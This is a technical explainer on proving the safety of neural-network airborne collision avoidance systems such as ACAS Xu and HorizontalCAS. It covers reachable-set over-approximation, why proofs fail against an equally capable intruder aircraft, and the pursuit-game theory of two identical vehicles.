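# Verifying learned collision avoidance against an intruder as capable as the protected aircraft

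## Collision avoidance by neural network, and what a closed-loop proof claims

An airborne collision avoidance system is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision. It tracks nearby traffic and issues a command to manoeuvre when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed to keep the aircraft apart. Certain commercial aircraft have had to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) since 1993. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems for airliners, helicopters and drones. Researchers have proposed running the drone version on neural networks.

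No finite number of test flights can show that such a network always steers well, so computer scientists try to prove it mathematically. Every such proof assumes something about how the other aircraft moves. Julian and Kochenderfer found in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that the proof can fail once the other aircraft manoeuvres as well as the protected one. The failure may mean that no controller could have avoided a collision, that this particular network steered badly, or that the method of proof was too coarse to tell.

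Engineers call the protected aircraft the ownship and the other one the intruder. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and, in studies that model altitude, within 100 ft vertically.

### A score for every situation

TCAS uses hand-written rules to choose its commands, called advisories. The rules extend both flight paths in straight lines, estimate how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass, and pick a climb or a descent on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). Pilots do not always follow advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed TCAS while the other followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction. TCAS did not reverse the first crew's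 advisory, and the aircraft collided.

ACAS X replaces the rules with an optimisation. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients: states (the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the advisories), probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and rewards. An NMAC carries a large penalty. An alert carries a small one, and so does reversing an earlier advisory. The solution is a score $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$, which a computer finds by applying the Bellman equation over and over until the scores settle:

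$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The calculation is easiest to picture working backwards from the moment of a possible collision, when it is obvious which states are bad. One second earlier, the score of "climb" is the small penalty for alerting plus the average score of the states that a climb might lead to, weighted by likelihood. The score of the best action becomes the value of that state, and the computation moves back another second. In flight, the system estimates its state once a second, looks up the score of each advisory and issues the one with the best score.

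ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its standards; ACAS Xr, for helicopters, is still in development, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the US accident investigation board. The standards body RTCA published the specification for ACAS Xu, the drone version, in December 2020, and RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) records that the FAA adopted it in an equipment order signed in February 2026.

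### A thousandfold compression

ACAS Xu's score table is too large for older avionics hardware. The system's horizontal logic describes an encounter by seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It offers five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, a strong left or right turn at 3° per second, and "clear of conflict", which commands nothing. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version downsampled by a factor of 180, which still had 120 million states and 600 million scores and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Any modern computer can hold that, but certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive,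 so they wanted something that would run on older hardware, where they put the practical limit at about 120 megabytes.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when the network undervalued the best advisory or overvalued another. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% with an ordinary penalty to 90–94%. The finished network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states.

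The single network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup. The team fixed this by splitting it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, these networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, though they reversed their advisories slightly more often. The networks can outperform the table they compress because they vary smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the value at the nearest one.

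Ten million simulated encounters cover only part of an infinite set, and Julian and colleagues concede that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The networks that they and others later verified approximate early prototypes of the ACAS X tables, or open imitations of them.

### One decision, or a whole encounter

The earliest proofs concerned single decisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that searches a region of inputs for one on which a network violates a stated property. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the region. The paper applied the solver to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For 42 of them, it proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under specified conditions. For one network, it proved that the output is "strong right" when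 a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Another property failed, and the solver returned an input on which the network contradicted the table.

These properties are open-loop, meaning that each relates one input to one output. They leave out what the aircraft does with the command and what the network will command a second later. Julian and Kochenderfer call them sanity checks, and their experiments show why. They built VerticalCAS, a small open imitation of the airliner system that commands climbs and descents, and let the pilot lag up to three seconds behind. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still acting on an older advisory, climbs through the intruder's altitude. The network now advises a climb, but the pilot is just starting the descent it advised earlier. Each advisory is sensible and would pass an open-loop check, yet the sequence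 can keep the two aircraft at the same height until they meet. Allowing the system only one reversal removed the problem.

Closed-loop verification is a proof about the whole cycle of sensing, commanding and moving, repeated for as long as the encounter lasts, so it needs a model of how aircraft move.

### The aircraft model and control authority

Most of the horizontal studies use the Dubins model, in which an aircraft flies in a plane at constant speed $v$ and steers only by changing its heading $\theta$:

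$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = w, \qquad |w| \le w_{\max}$$

Two aircraft have six coordinates between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, puts one aircraft at the origin and so reduces the problem to three variables. With the ownship (subscript $o$) at the origin and pointing along the first axis, the intruder (subscript $i$) has position $(x_1, x_2)$ and relative heading $x_3$, and

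$$\dot{x}_1 = -v_o + v_i\cos x_3 + w_o x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = v_i \sin x_3 - w_o x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = w_i - w_o$$

The terms with $w_o$ appear because the axes rotate when the ownship turns.

Control authority is how strongly an aircraft can change its motion. Even this simple model has several measures of it: the speed $v$, the turn rate $w$ (in radians per second), the turn radius $v/w$ and the lateral acceleration $vw$. At 200 ft/s, ACAS Xu's strong turn of 3° per second gives a radius of about 3,800 ft and a lateral acceleration of 10.5 ft/s², a third of gravity. At 1,200 ft/s, the top of the networks' training range, the same turn rate gives a radius of nearly 23,000 ft and an acceleration of almost twice gravity.

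So two aircraft can match on one measure and differ on another. An intruder at 400 ft/s that can pull the same lateral acceleration as an ownship at 200 ft/s has twice the speed, half the turn rate and four times the turn radius. It will catch the ownship in any straight chase, but it cannot follow it round a tight turn. "As capable as the protected aircraft" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which quantities are equal.

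### Reachable sets and over-approximation

A closed-loop proof has to cover infinitely many trajectories, so it tracks whole sets of states at once. Forward reachability starts from every state in which an encounter can begin and works out where the system can go. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small boxes called cells. For each cell, a verification tool lists the advisories the network could issue at some point inside it. The method then assumes the network could issue any of those advisories at any point in the cell, computes bounds on where the aircraft could be a second later, and marks every cell those bounds touch. It repeats this second by second. If it marks an NMAC cell, the proof fails. If the marked set stops changing and contains no NMAC cell, the system is safe for all later time, because further steps would add no new cells.

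Bak and Tran (2022) use backward reachability in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They start from the collision states, compute which states could have led there one second earlier, and keep only those in which the network would have issued the command that leads there. They repeat this until no predecessors remain or they reach a valid initial state, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart.

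Julian and Kochenderfer's forward method computes an over-approximation. The marked set contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot, because the method does not record where in a cell the aircraft was. The proof is valid because no reachable state is left out, so if the set contains no NMAC, the system cannot reach one. But an NMAC in the set may be a state the system cannot reach. With VerticalCAS, they first assumed that the pilot accelerates almost exactly as advised, then loosened the assumption step by step. With 5 ft/s² of slack in either direction, they could still prove safety, with 101 ft of vertical separation when the aircraft met horizontally, one foot more than the limit. With 6 ft/s², the computed separation fell to 12 ft, which does not show that a real aircraft would have collided.

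A companion paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), indicates how large the artefact can be. It applies the same technique to a textbook problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The engine command is −1, 0 or 1, and a disturbance of up to $w$ (here not a turn rate) is added to it. The technique proved that the car reaches the top for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulated runs in which the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car reached the top at every level below 0.5. Simulation can't rule out failures in runs that weren't tried, but the gap suggests that the proven limit could be as little as half the true one.

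### Why improbable motions count

The score table and the proof rest on very different assumptions about the intruder. In VerticalCAS's decision process, the intruder can accelerate up or down at up to an eighth of gravity. Each second, it has a one in four chance of accelerating upward at that limit, the same chance of accelerating downward at it, and a one in two chance of holding course. The probability that it accelerates upward at the limit for 40 consecutive seconds is therefore 0.25⁴⁰, less than one in 10²⁴, so this manoeuvre has a negligible effect on the expected score and hence on the optimisation.

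A reachable set carries no probabilities. A motion is either inside the intruder bound, meaning the limits that the proof places on the intruder, or outside it. The proof must therefore exclude an NMAC that is, in Julian and Kochenderfer's words, possible "with any probability, no matter how small". This includes an NMAC with an intruder that makes the worst possible move every second, whether by chance or in deliberate pursuit. A bell-shaped distribution of disturbances is useless to such a proof because it is unbounded, so its tail always includes disturbances that lead to a collision.

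The bound on the intruder's acceleration has to be tight enough for the proof to succeed. The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder has no vertical acceleration at all. The result holds for a range of ownship pilots, from sluggish to abrupt, and for an intruder in level flight.

### Three reasons for a failed proof

To verify a fixed controller $\pi$ is to ask whether some permitted intruder motion $d(\cdot)$ causes a collision with it. The starting states for which the answer is yes form the controller-unsafe set:

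$$U_\pi = \{x_0 : \exists\, d(\cdot)\ \exists\, t\ \text{ such that } x(t) \text{ is an NMAC when the ownship follows } \pi\}$$

The game of pursuit poses a harder task for the intruder. It must have a strategy $\sigma$ that works against every steering $u(\cdot)$ open to the ownship. The states from which it has one form the forced-collision set:

$$F = \{x_0 : \exists\, \sigma\ \forall\, u(\cdot)\ \exists\, t\ \text{ such that } x(t) \text{ is an NMAC when the intruder flies } \sigma[u]\}$$

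The strategy may react to the ownship's current actions but not to its future ones. Mitchell defines this set for two identical Dubins vehicles as a backward reachable set with opposing inputs. Numerical methods compute such sets by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

The flagged set $G$ consists of the starting states that the verification method cannot show to be safe. The three sets are nested:

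$$F \subseteq U_\pi \subseteq G$$

The left-hand inclusion holds because an intruder strategy that defeats every steering also defeats the steering that $\pi$ would order. The right-hand inclusion holds because an over-approximation never marks a state as safe if a collision is possible from it. Both inclusions require the same intruder bound and the same definition of a collision throughout, and an ownship that can do in the game everything that the controller can order.

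A chase along a line shows how much the sets can differ. The intruder starts a whole number of units behind the ownship and collides with it if the gap falls to zero or below within four seconds. The intruder can move up to 3 units a second and the ownship up to 2. When both move at full speed, the gap shrinks by one unit a second, so the ownship cannot escape from a gap of 4 or less. If the ownship's controller always moves it at 1 unit a second instead, the gap can shrink by two units a second, and the intruder can force a collision from any gap up to 8.

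Finally, suppose the verification method groups gaps into cells of three: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and so on. A gap that starts at 11 actually shrinks to 3, and the ownship survives. But the method tracks only the cell, 10–12, and a gap of 10 could shrink to 8 after one second. The method therefore marks the whole cell 7–9 as possible and continues from the smallest gap in it, 7. The computed gap falls by a full cell every second until the method reports a collision. As a result, the method flags every starting gap up to 12.

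| Set of starting gaps | Intruder's top speed 3 | Intruder's top speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-collision | 4 or less | none |
| Controller-unsafe (ownship always moves at 1) | 8 or less | 4 or less |
| Flagged (cells of three) | 12 or less | 12 or less |

When the intruder is slowed to the ownship's top speed, it can no longer force a collision, but the flagged set stays the same, so a reader who saw only the bottom row could not tell that anything had changed. The remedy depends on the gap. In the middle column, cells of two would clear the gaps from 9 to 12, and a controller that fled at full speed would save the ownship at gaps from 5 to 8. For a gap of 4 or less, nothing helps except a weaker intruder or a rule that keeps it from getting so close. Equal speed empties the forced-collision set here only because the ownship already points the right way; in two dimensions it may have to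 turn first.

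## HorizontalCAS: a safety proof that fails for an equally fast intruder

Julian and Kochenderfer encountered the problem of an equally capable intruder while verifying HorizontalCAS, an open imitation of the drone system ACAS Xu. They wrote it because parts of the ACAS X family were not yet public. HorizontalCAS issues the same five advisories as ACAS Xu, once a second, to an ownship flying at 200 ft/s. The intruder flies at 185 ft/s, and neither aircraft changes speed. The state therefore has three continuous variables (the intruder's two position coordinates and its relative heading), plus the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. From then on, they must be at least 500 ft apart horizontally.

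The two researchers computed a 40.6-megabyte score table and trained 40 small networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and eight values of τ between 0 and 60 seconds. In use, the system rounds τ down to the nearest of these eight values. The networks take up 442 kilobytes and pick the same advisory as the table 97.9% of the time.

### One second of the proof

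The forward method fits in one formula. Let $\mathcal{R}_t$ be the set of marked cells after $t$ seconds, $\mathcal{A}_c$ the advisories that a verification tool called ReluVal finds possible in cell $c$, and $B_{c,a}$ a box that contains every state the aircraft could reach from $c$ in one second under advisory $a$. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \{\, c' : c' \cap B_{c,a} \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for some } c \in \mathcal{R}_t \text{ and } a \in \mathcal{A}_c \,\}$$

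The box comes from integrating the Dubins equations over one second, during which both aircraft hold their turn rates. In axes fixed to the ownship's position and heading at the start of that second, the intruder's new relative position is

$$x_1' = x_1 + v_i\,\frac{\sin(x_3+w_i)-\sin x_3}{w_i} - v_o\,\frac{\sin w_o}{w_o}$$

$$x_2' = x_2 + v_i\,\frac{\cos x_3-\cos(x_3+w_i)}{w_i} - v_o\,\frac{1-\cos w_o}{w_o}$$

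and its relative heading becomes $x_3 + w_i - w_o$. A rotation by $w_o$ then lines the axes up with the ownship's nose again.

These formulas are exact for a single state, but a cell contains a range of positions and headings. The method adds up the worst value of each term, even where those values belong to different headings. Rotation also enlarges the box, because a tilted square does not fit inside an upright square of the same size. After a turn of 3.5°, the upright box must be about 6% wider. The method then marks the whole of every cell the box touches, however slightly.

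Katz, Julian and colleagues developed the method further in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), where they call the corresponding loss worst-case transition error. They distinguish it from policy over-approximation error, which means that the computed ownship may turn the wrong way anywhere in a cell if the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" runs through it.

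To keep these errors small, Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks on Cartesian coordinates, because the polar coordinates that ACAS Xu uses gave loose bounds. They also made the cells smallest around the ownship and on the approaches to it, and divided the relative heading into 360 one-degree slices, for a total of 74.1 million cells. Checking each cell for five advisories in 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

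### A slower intruder that flies straight

The starting set contains every cell at τ = 80 seconds, including those in which the intruder is directly above or below the ownship. Each second, the method also adds the cells at the edge of sensing range, in case another intruder appears there. As τ counts down, the network's advisories create an empty zone around the ownship, and at τ = 0 this zone covers the whole NMAC region. But the aircraft might then stay at the same altitude indefinitely, so the computation continues with τ fixed at 0. After another 115 seconds, the set stopped changing. The proved separation was 1,046 ft, about twice the distance that defines an NMAC.

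Julian and Kochenderfer also worked out how close an intruder may already be when the system first reacts to it. They excluded a circle of positions from the starting set and tried two sizes, both extending 2,000 ft behind the ownship. The computed set still reached an NMAC when the circle extended 10,000 ft ahead, but not when it extended 11,600 ft ahead. The circle extends farther ahead than behind because an intruder ahead may be closing at 385 ft/s, while a slower one behind can only fall back.

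The proof of 1,046 ft assumes that the intruder flies perfectly straight and the ownship executes every turn exactly. A single parameter δ, in degrees per second, sets how freely both aircraft may turn, and the proof is for δ = 0. The intruder may turn at up to δ in either direction, as may the ownship under "clear of conflict". On a weak advisory the ownship turns at 1.5° ± δ per second, and on a strong one at 3.5° ± δ per second.

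The decision process behind the score table allows much more manoeuvring than the proof does. Its intruder turns at up to 1° per second, its ownship may turn at up to 1.5° per second when it has no advisory, and a strong turn can be anywhere from 2° to 4° per second. The proof covers the resulting networks only against an intruder that never turns.

### How little turning breaks it

A slight increase in δ made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer considered using smaller cells but chose to make the network more cautious. They lowered the penalty for alerting and retrained, and the new networks issued turn advisories earlier and more often. These networks were provably safe at δ = 0.2. An intruder limited to 0.2° per second and flying at 185 ft/s has a turn radius of 53,000 ft, about ten miles. It needs seven and a half minutes to turn 90°, compared with a minute and a half at the 1°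 per second assumed in training.

The method also failed when the researchers allowed for errors in the ownship's sensors. With position errors of up to 5% of the range, many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right", whatever the previous advisory had been. In the analysis, the ownship could then reverse its turn repeatedly until the intruder arrived. The researchers suggest penalising reversals more heavily, or limiting their number as they had done for VerticalCAS.

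A follow-up study, *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives a better idea of how much of this fragility comes from the method. Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same technique to networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the member of the family for small drones. The ownship flew at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s without turning. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells but proved a separation of 1,000 ft with 34.6 million. Only the grid had changed, so the first failure came entirely from the verification method.

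They then relaxed the turn limits on the finer grid and ran the same test on both the original score table and the networks. They also repeated everything for encounters where the intruder starts at the ownship's altitude, at the edge of sensing range.

| δ (°/s) | Networks, any starting altitude | Table, any starting altitude | Networks, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
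| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 ft | 460 ft |

The proof fails if the computed separation is below 500 ft, though Irfan and colleagues point out that over-approximation may be the cause. The method has difficulty with intruders that start overhead or underneath. When these are excluded, the networks pass at every δ in the table.

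The one-degree heading cells may explain part of the pattern, though neither study offers this explanation. With δ = 0.1 and no advisory for the ownship, each aircraft can turn by at most 0.1° in a second, so their relative heading can change by at most 0.2°. A cell that covers headings from 0° to 1° therefore spreads to the range from −0.2° to 1.2°. This range overlaps the cells on either side, and the method marks both of them in full. The next second starts from −1° to 2° and adds another full cell on each side. The computed range of relative headings therefore grows by 1° per second in each direction, five times faster than the two aircraft could actually change it.

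The arithmetic is different when the ownship is turning on an advisory. A turn of 1.5° or 3.5° makes a one-degree heading cell overlap two others, with half a degree to spare at each end. Extra slack adds no more heading cells until 2δ exceeds half a degree, or δ exceeds 0.25. In the same-altitude runs, the proved separation barely changes between δ = 0.1 and 0.2, then falls by more than 1,200 ft between 0.2 and 0.3, for both the networks and the table. An aircraft that can turn at 0.3° per second is only slightly more dangerous than one that can turn at 0.2°, so the sudden drop looks like an effect of the grid. The first threshold, just above zero, is less clear in the data, since the proved separation falls there by nearly 1,000 ft for the table but by only about 55 ft for the networks.

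### VerticalCAS and the level intruder

VerticalCAS, the companion system that commands climbs and descents, was easier to verify, requiring 653,600 cells and 5.54 CPU-hours. With the ownship accelerating at the average rate for each advisory, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The computed set settled 29 seconds later, with a separation of 530 ft.

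Julian and Kochenderfer continued their analysis past the moment of horizontal overlap because the intruder might be flying in the same direction at the same speed, in which case it would stay above or below the ownship. Equal horizontal speed defeats the HorizontalCAS proof but does no harm here, because only the ownship can maneuver vertically, the one dimension that decides the outcome. It accelerates at more than 12 ft/s² when it receives an advisory to climb or descend, while the intruder flies level throughout. The researchers removed the intruder's climb rate from the networks' inputs.

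An earlier check of VerticalCAS networks had given much worse results. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues called an advisory "safeable" if the ownship could follow it for a second and still escape by the strongest available climb or descent. They searched for states in which the network gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 found such a state. Most of these states involved "clear of conflict", and after that advisory they were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

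Those networks were larger and had the intruder's climb rate as an input, so the two results concern different controllers. But a single network could also fail the first test and pass the second. Julian (2020) explains in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* that a bad advisory in some state is harmless if the network's earlier advisories always keep the aircraft out of that state. A reachable set accounts for this automatically, but a method that examines decisions one at a time cannot.

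VerticalCAS has since become a standard test for verification software, but the intruder still does not manoeuvre. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), part of an annual comparison of such tools, describes a test of one called CORA on an ownship about 130 ft above the intruder and descending towards it. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the property for the two slower of four descent rates and refuted it for the two faster ones. If the pilot always chose the worst acceleration, CORA proved the property only for the slowest rate.

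These refutations do not contradict the 2019 proof. The benchmark requires the ownship to stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder for ten seconds, starting 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An ownship that descends through the intruder's altitude 15 seconds before losing horizontal separation violates the property without coming near an NMAC.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids grids. It starts from a set of permitted commands already proved safe for unlimited time and checks that the network always chooses from that set. On the vertical collision avoidance problem, it proves some scenarios safe and, for the others, lists all the regions where the network breaks the rules. The check either succeeds or produces counterexamples, so an analyst does not have to wonder whether smaller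 cells would have made the proof succeed.

### Equal speeds

When Julian and Kochenderfer gave the intruder the same speed as the ownship in HorizontalCAS, they could not verify safety. They attribute this to over-approximation, which gradually brought the intruder closer in the computed set than a real one could get, until the set contained an NMAC. More broadly, they conclude that the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder whose control authority equals or exceeds the ownship's, because such an intruder "will be able to chase the ownship into an NMAC".

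An error in the computed set enlarges only the flagged set, while a successful chase would put the starting state in the controller-unsafe set, and perhaps in the forced-collision set as well. The equal-speed runs are evidence of such an error but provide little evidence about whether a chase could succeed. Julian and Kochenderfer do not report the turn limits for these runs, but none of their HorizontalCAS proofs allowed the intruder more than 0.2° per second. If the same limits applied here, the intruder matched the ownship only in speed. The ownship could turn 90° in 26 seconds, while the intruder would need at least seven and a half minutes, so it could hardly pursue the ownship. The general claim about control authority may still be true, but it needs a separate argument. The exact theory of pursuit games provides one for two identical aircraft.

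The equal-speed case has since become the default. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public HorizontalCAS code fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, so anyone who builds on it uses speeds for which the 2019 study has no proof. Christensen and colleagues use the code to test a way of certifying networks. They check the network against the score table at every grid point and store the points where it errs in a small lookup table, which the system consults first in flight. The combined system reproduces the score table exactly at all grid points.

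This guarantees only that the system follows the score table, which may also be unsafe against a given intruder. In the ACAS sXu tests with an intruder starting at any altitude, Irfan and colleagues could prove the networks safe at δ = 0.1 but could not prove the table used to train them safe, so a perfect copy of that table would have failed the same test.

### Cell leakage

A hypothetical tail chase shows how a computed intruder can catch an ownship that a real intruder cannot. Both aircraft fly straight at 200 ft/s, with the intruder between 2,000 and 2,100 ft behind. The cells are 100 ft wide, and the bounds on the motion are off by 1 ft per second in either direction. Of these figures, only the ownship's speed comes from the 2019 study.

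The real gap never changes, but the method computes a gap of between 1,999 and 2,101 ft after one second. This range overlaps the cell from 1,900 to 2,000 ft, so the method marks the whole cell and must then consider gaps as small as 1,900 ft. A second later, the smallest gap is 1,800 ft. In the computation, an error of 1 ft therefore lets the intruder gain 100 ft per second and come within 500 ft after 16 seconds.

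Smaller cells slow the phantom down. With cells 10 ft wide, it gains 10 ft per second and takes about two and a half minutes to reach an NMAC, so a proof limited to the first two minutes would succeed. But the method continues until the set stops changing, which will not happen before the set includes an NMAC.

Julian and Kochenderfer describe a related difficulty in their paper on the method. A cell that can reach itself in one step stays in every later reachable set, so they recommend dividing such cells until the pieces can no longer reach themselves. This worked for the car in the valley, which moves relative to the grid except at a few points. In a tail chase at equal speed, the relative motion is zero, so each piece can still reach itself, however small it is. With any error, it can also reach its neighbours.

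Katz and colleagues build their adaptive grid by first splitting cells where the network might issue more than one advisory. This reduces policy error, but the leak in the tail chase occurs even if the network issues the same advisory everywhere.

The leak stops if the ownship is 15 ft/s faster, as in the successful HorizontalCAS proof. After one second the computed gap is between 2,014 and 2,116 ft. The box no longer touches the cell from 1,900 to 2,000 ft, so the phantom makes no progress, however long the computation runs. The same would be true for any error of less than 15 ft per second. With an error of 20 ft, the range would start at 1,995 ft and the leak would resume. The HorizontalCAS intruder's 15 ft/s speed disadvantage therefore also serves as a margin for the method's own errors. In a straight tail chase, a verifier that tracked the gap exactly would not need that margin.

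### Corner cutting

A real intruder can also gain on an ownship of the same speed if the ownship wastes distance. In another invented example, the intruder is 2,000 ft directly behind, and both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s. The ownship makes a needless 90° turn at 3° per second. The turn takes 30 seconds and follows a 6,000 ft arc with a radius of 3,820 ft, which leaves the ownship 3,820 ft further forward and 3,820 ft to the side.

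The intruder does not follow the arc. It heads straight for the point where the ownship will come out of the turn, at a distance of

$$\sqrt{(2000+3820)^2+3820^2} \approx 6960 \text{ ft}$$

The intruder covers 6,000 ft of this distance in 30 seconds, reducing the gap from 2,000 ft to about 960 ft. If the ownship then makes a second 90° turn in either direction, the intruder can get within 500 ft. The calculation favors the intruder by assuming that it changes direction instantly and knows in advance where the ownship is going.

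The aircraft really do meet, so finer cells would not remove this kind of failure. The intruder did not force the meeting, since the ownship would have kept its full 2,000 ft by flying straight on. The starting state belongs to the controller-unsafe set of any controller that makes such turns, and the remedy is a controller that does not make them. Even with such a controller, the ownship's route may contain turns. A pilot under "clear of conflict" is free to follow the flight plan, but the HorizontalCAS proof excludes these turns by assuming that an ownship without an advisory flies straight, or very nearly so.

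## Two identical aircraft: when the pursuer can force a collision

Long before anyone proposed neural networks for collision avoidance, mathematicians studying pursuit games had worked out whether an intruder could catch an ownship that has the same speed and turn limits and makes no needless turns.

Rufus Isaacs devised the game of two cars in the 1950s. A pursuer and an evader each move at a fixed speed and have a minimum turn radius. In an encounter between aircraft, the intruder is the pursuer and the ownship is the evader. Isaacs partly solved the game for a faster pursuer. Merz (1972), in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, solved it for two vehicles with the same speed and turn radius. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, wrote out the formulas step by step and adapted them to aircraft. Buzikov and Galyaev (2022), in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, extended the description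 to every collision distance.

### The collision cylinder

Both aircraft fly at speed $v$ and can turn at any rate up to $W$ in either direction. The Dubins equations for their relative motion then become

$$\dot{x} = f(x, w_o, w_i) = \begin{pmatrix} -v + v\cos x_3 + w_o x_2 \\ v\sin x_3 - w_o x_1 \\ w_i - w_o \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |w_o| \le W,\ |w_i| \le W$$

Neither aircraft can climb or descend. They collide when they come within a distance $r$ of each other, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} \le r$, whatever their headings. In the three-dimensional space of relative states, the collision states form a cylinder of radius $r$ whose vertical axis is relative heading. Heading wraps around, so the top of the cylinder joins the bottom.

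Apart from scale, the game depends only on $b = r/R$, the ratio of the collision distance $r$ to the turn radius $R = v/W$. At 200 ft/s and 3° per second, the turn radius is 3,820 ft, so $b$ is 0.131 for an NMAC distance of 500 ft.

### Who knows what

The outcome of a pursuit can depend on what each side knows about the other's steering. If both pilots had to commit to a whole manoeuvre in advance, neither could react, and we would learn little about a controller that observes the traffic every second. If the intruder could see the ownship's future turns, it would have an advantage that no real aircraft has.

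*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) defines the forced-collision set by giving the intruder a nonanticipative strategy. This means that if two steering histories of the ownship agree up to time $t$, the intruder's responses to them must also agree up to time $t$. The intruder thus knows the ownship's present turn rate as well as the state. The ownship knows the state and how the intruder would respond to any turn.

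Real controllers work from the state alone. Mitchell and colleagues chose the nonanticipative rule because it leads to an equation they could solve and because it gives any advantage to the intruder. So for controllers that use state feedback, the forced-collision set they compute includes every state from which the intruder can force a collision.

For two Dubins vehicles, seeing the other aircraft's controls gives no advantage over knowing the state alone. No term in the formula for $f$ contains both $w_o$ and $w_i$, a property that Mitchell calls separability, so the best turn for either aircraft at a given instant does not depend on how the other is turning at that instant.

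### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The forced-collision set comes from a function $\phi(x,t)$, where time $t$ runs from $-T$ to 0. The function is negative or zero at states from which the intruder can force a collision by time 0, and positive elsewhere. Its value is the closest approach that the intruder can guarantee in the time available, minus $r$. It satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial t} + \min\left[0,\ H(x, \nabla\phi)\right] = 0, \qquad \phi(x,0) = \sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2} - r$$

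$$H(x,p) = \max_{|w_o| \le W}\ \min_{|w_i| \le W}\ p \cdot f(x, w_o, w_i)$$

The condition at $t = 0$ describes the collision cylinder: with no time left, the intruder wins only if it is already within $r$. The computation then works backwards. The gradient $p = \nabla\phi$ points in the direction in which the ownship's safety increases fastest, so $p \cdot f$ is the rate at which safety changes along a trajectory. The ownship chooses $w_o$ to make this rate as large as possible and the intruder chooses $w_i$ to make it as small as possible. Written out, their contest comes to

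$$H = -p_1 v(1-\cos x_3) + p_2 v\sin x_3 + W\,|p_1x_2 - p_2x_1 - p_3| - W\,|p_3|$$

The first two terms are the change in safety if neither aircraft turns. The third is what the ownship can gain by turning, and the fourth is what the intruder can take away by turning. Because of the absolute values, each aircraft does best by turning as hard as it can to one side, unless the quantity between the bars is zero.

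The minimum with zero prevents an ownship that flew through the collision zone and out the other side before $t = 0$ from counting as safe. It ensures that $\phi$ can only fall as the computation moves back in time, so a state that enters the forced-collision set stays there. Mitchell and colleagues get the same effect in their proof by letting the intruder freeze the game once it has reached the ownship.

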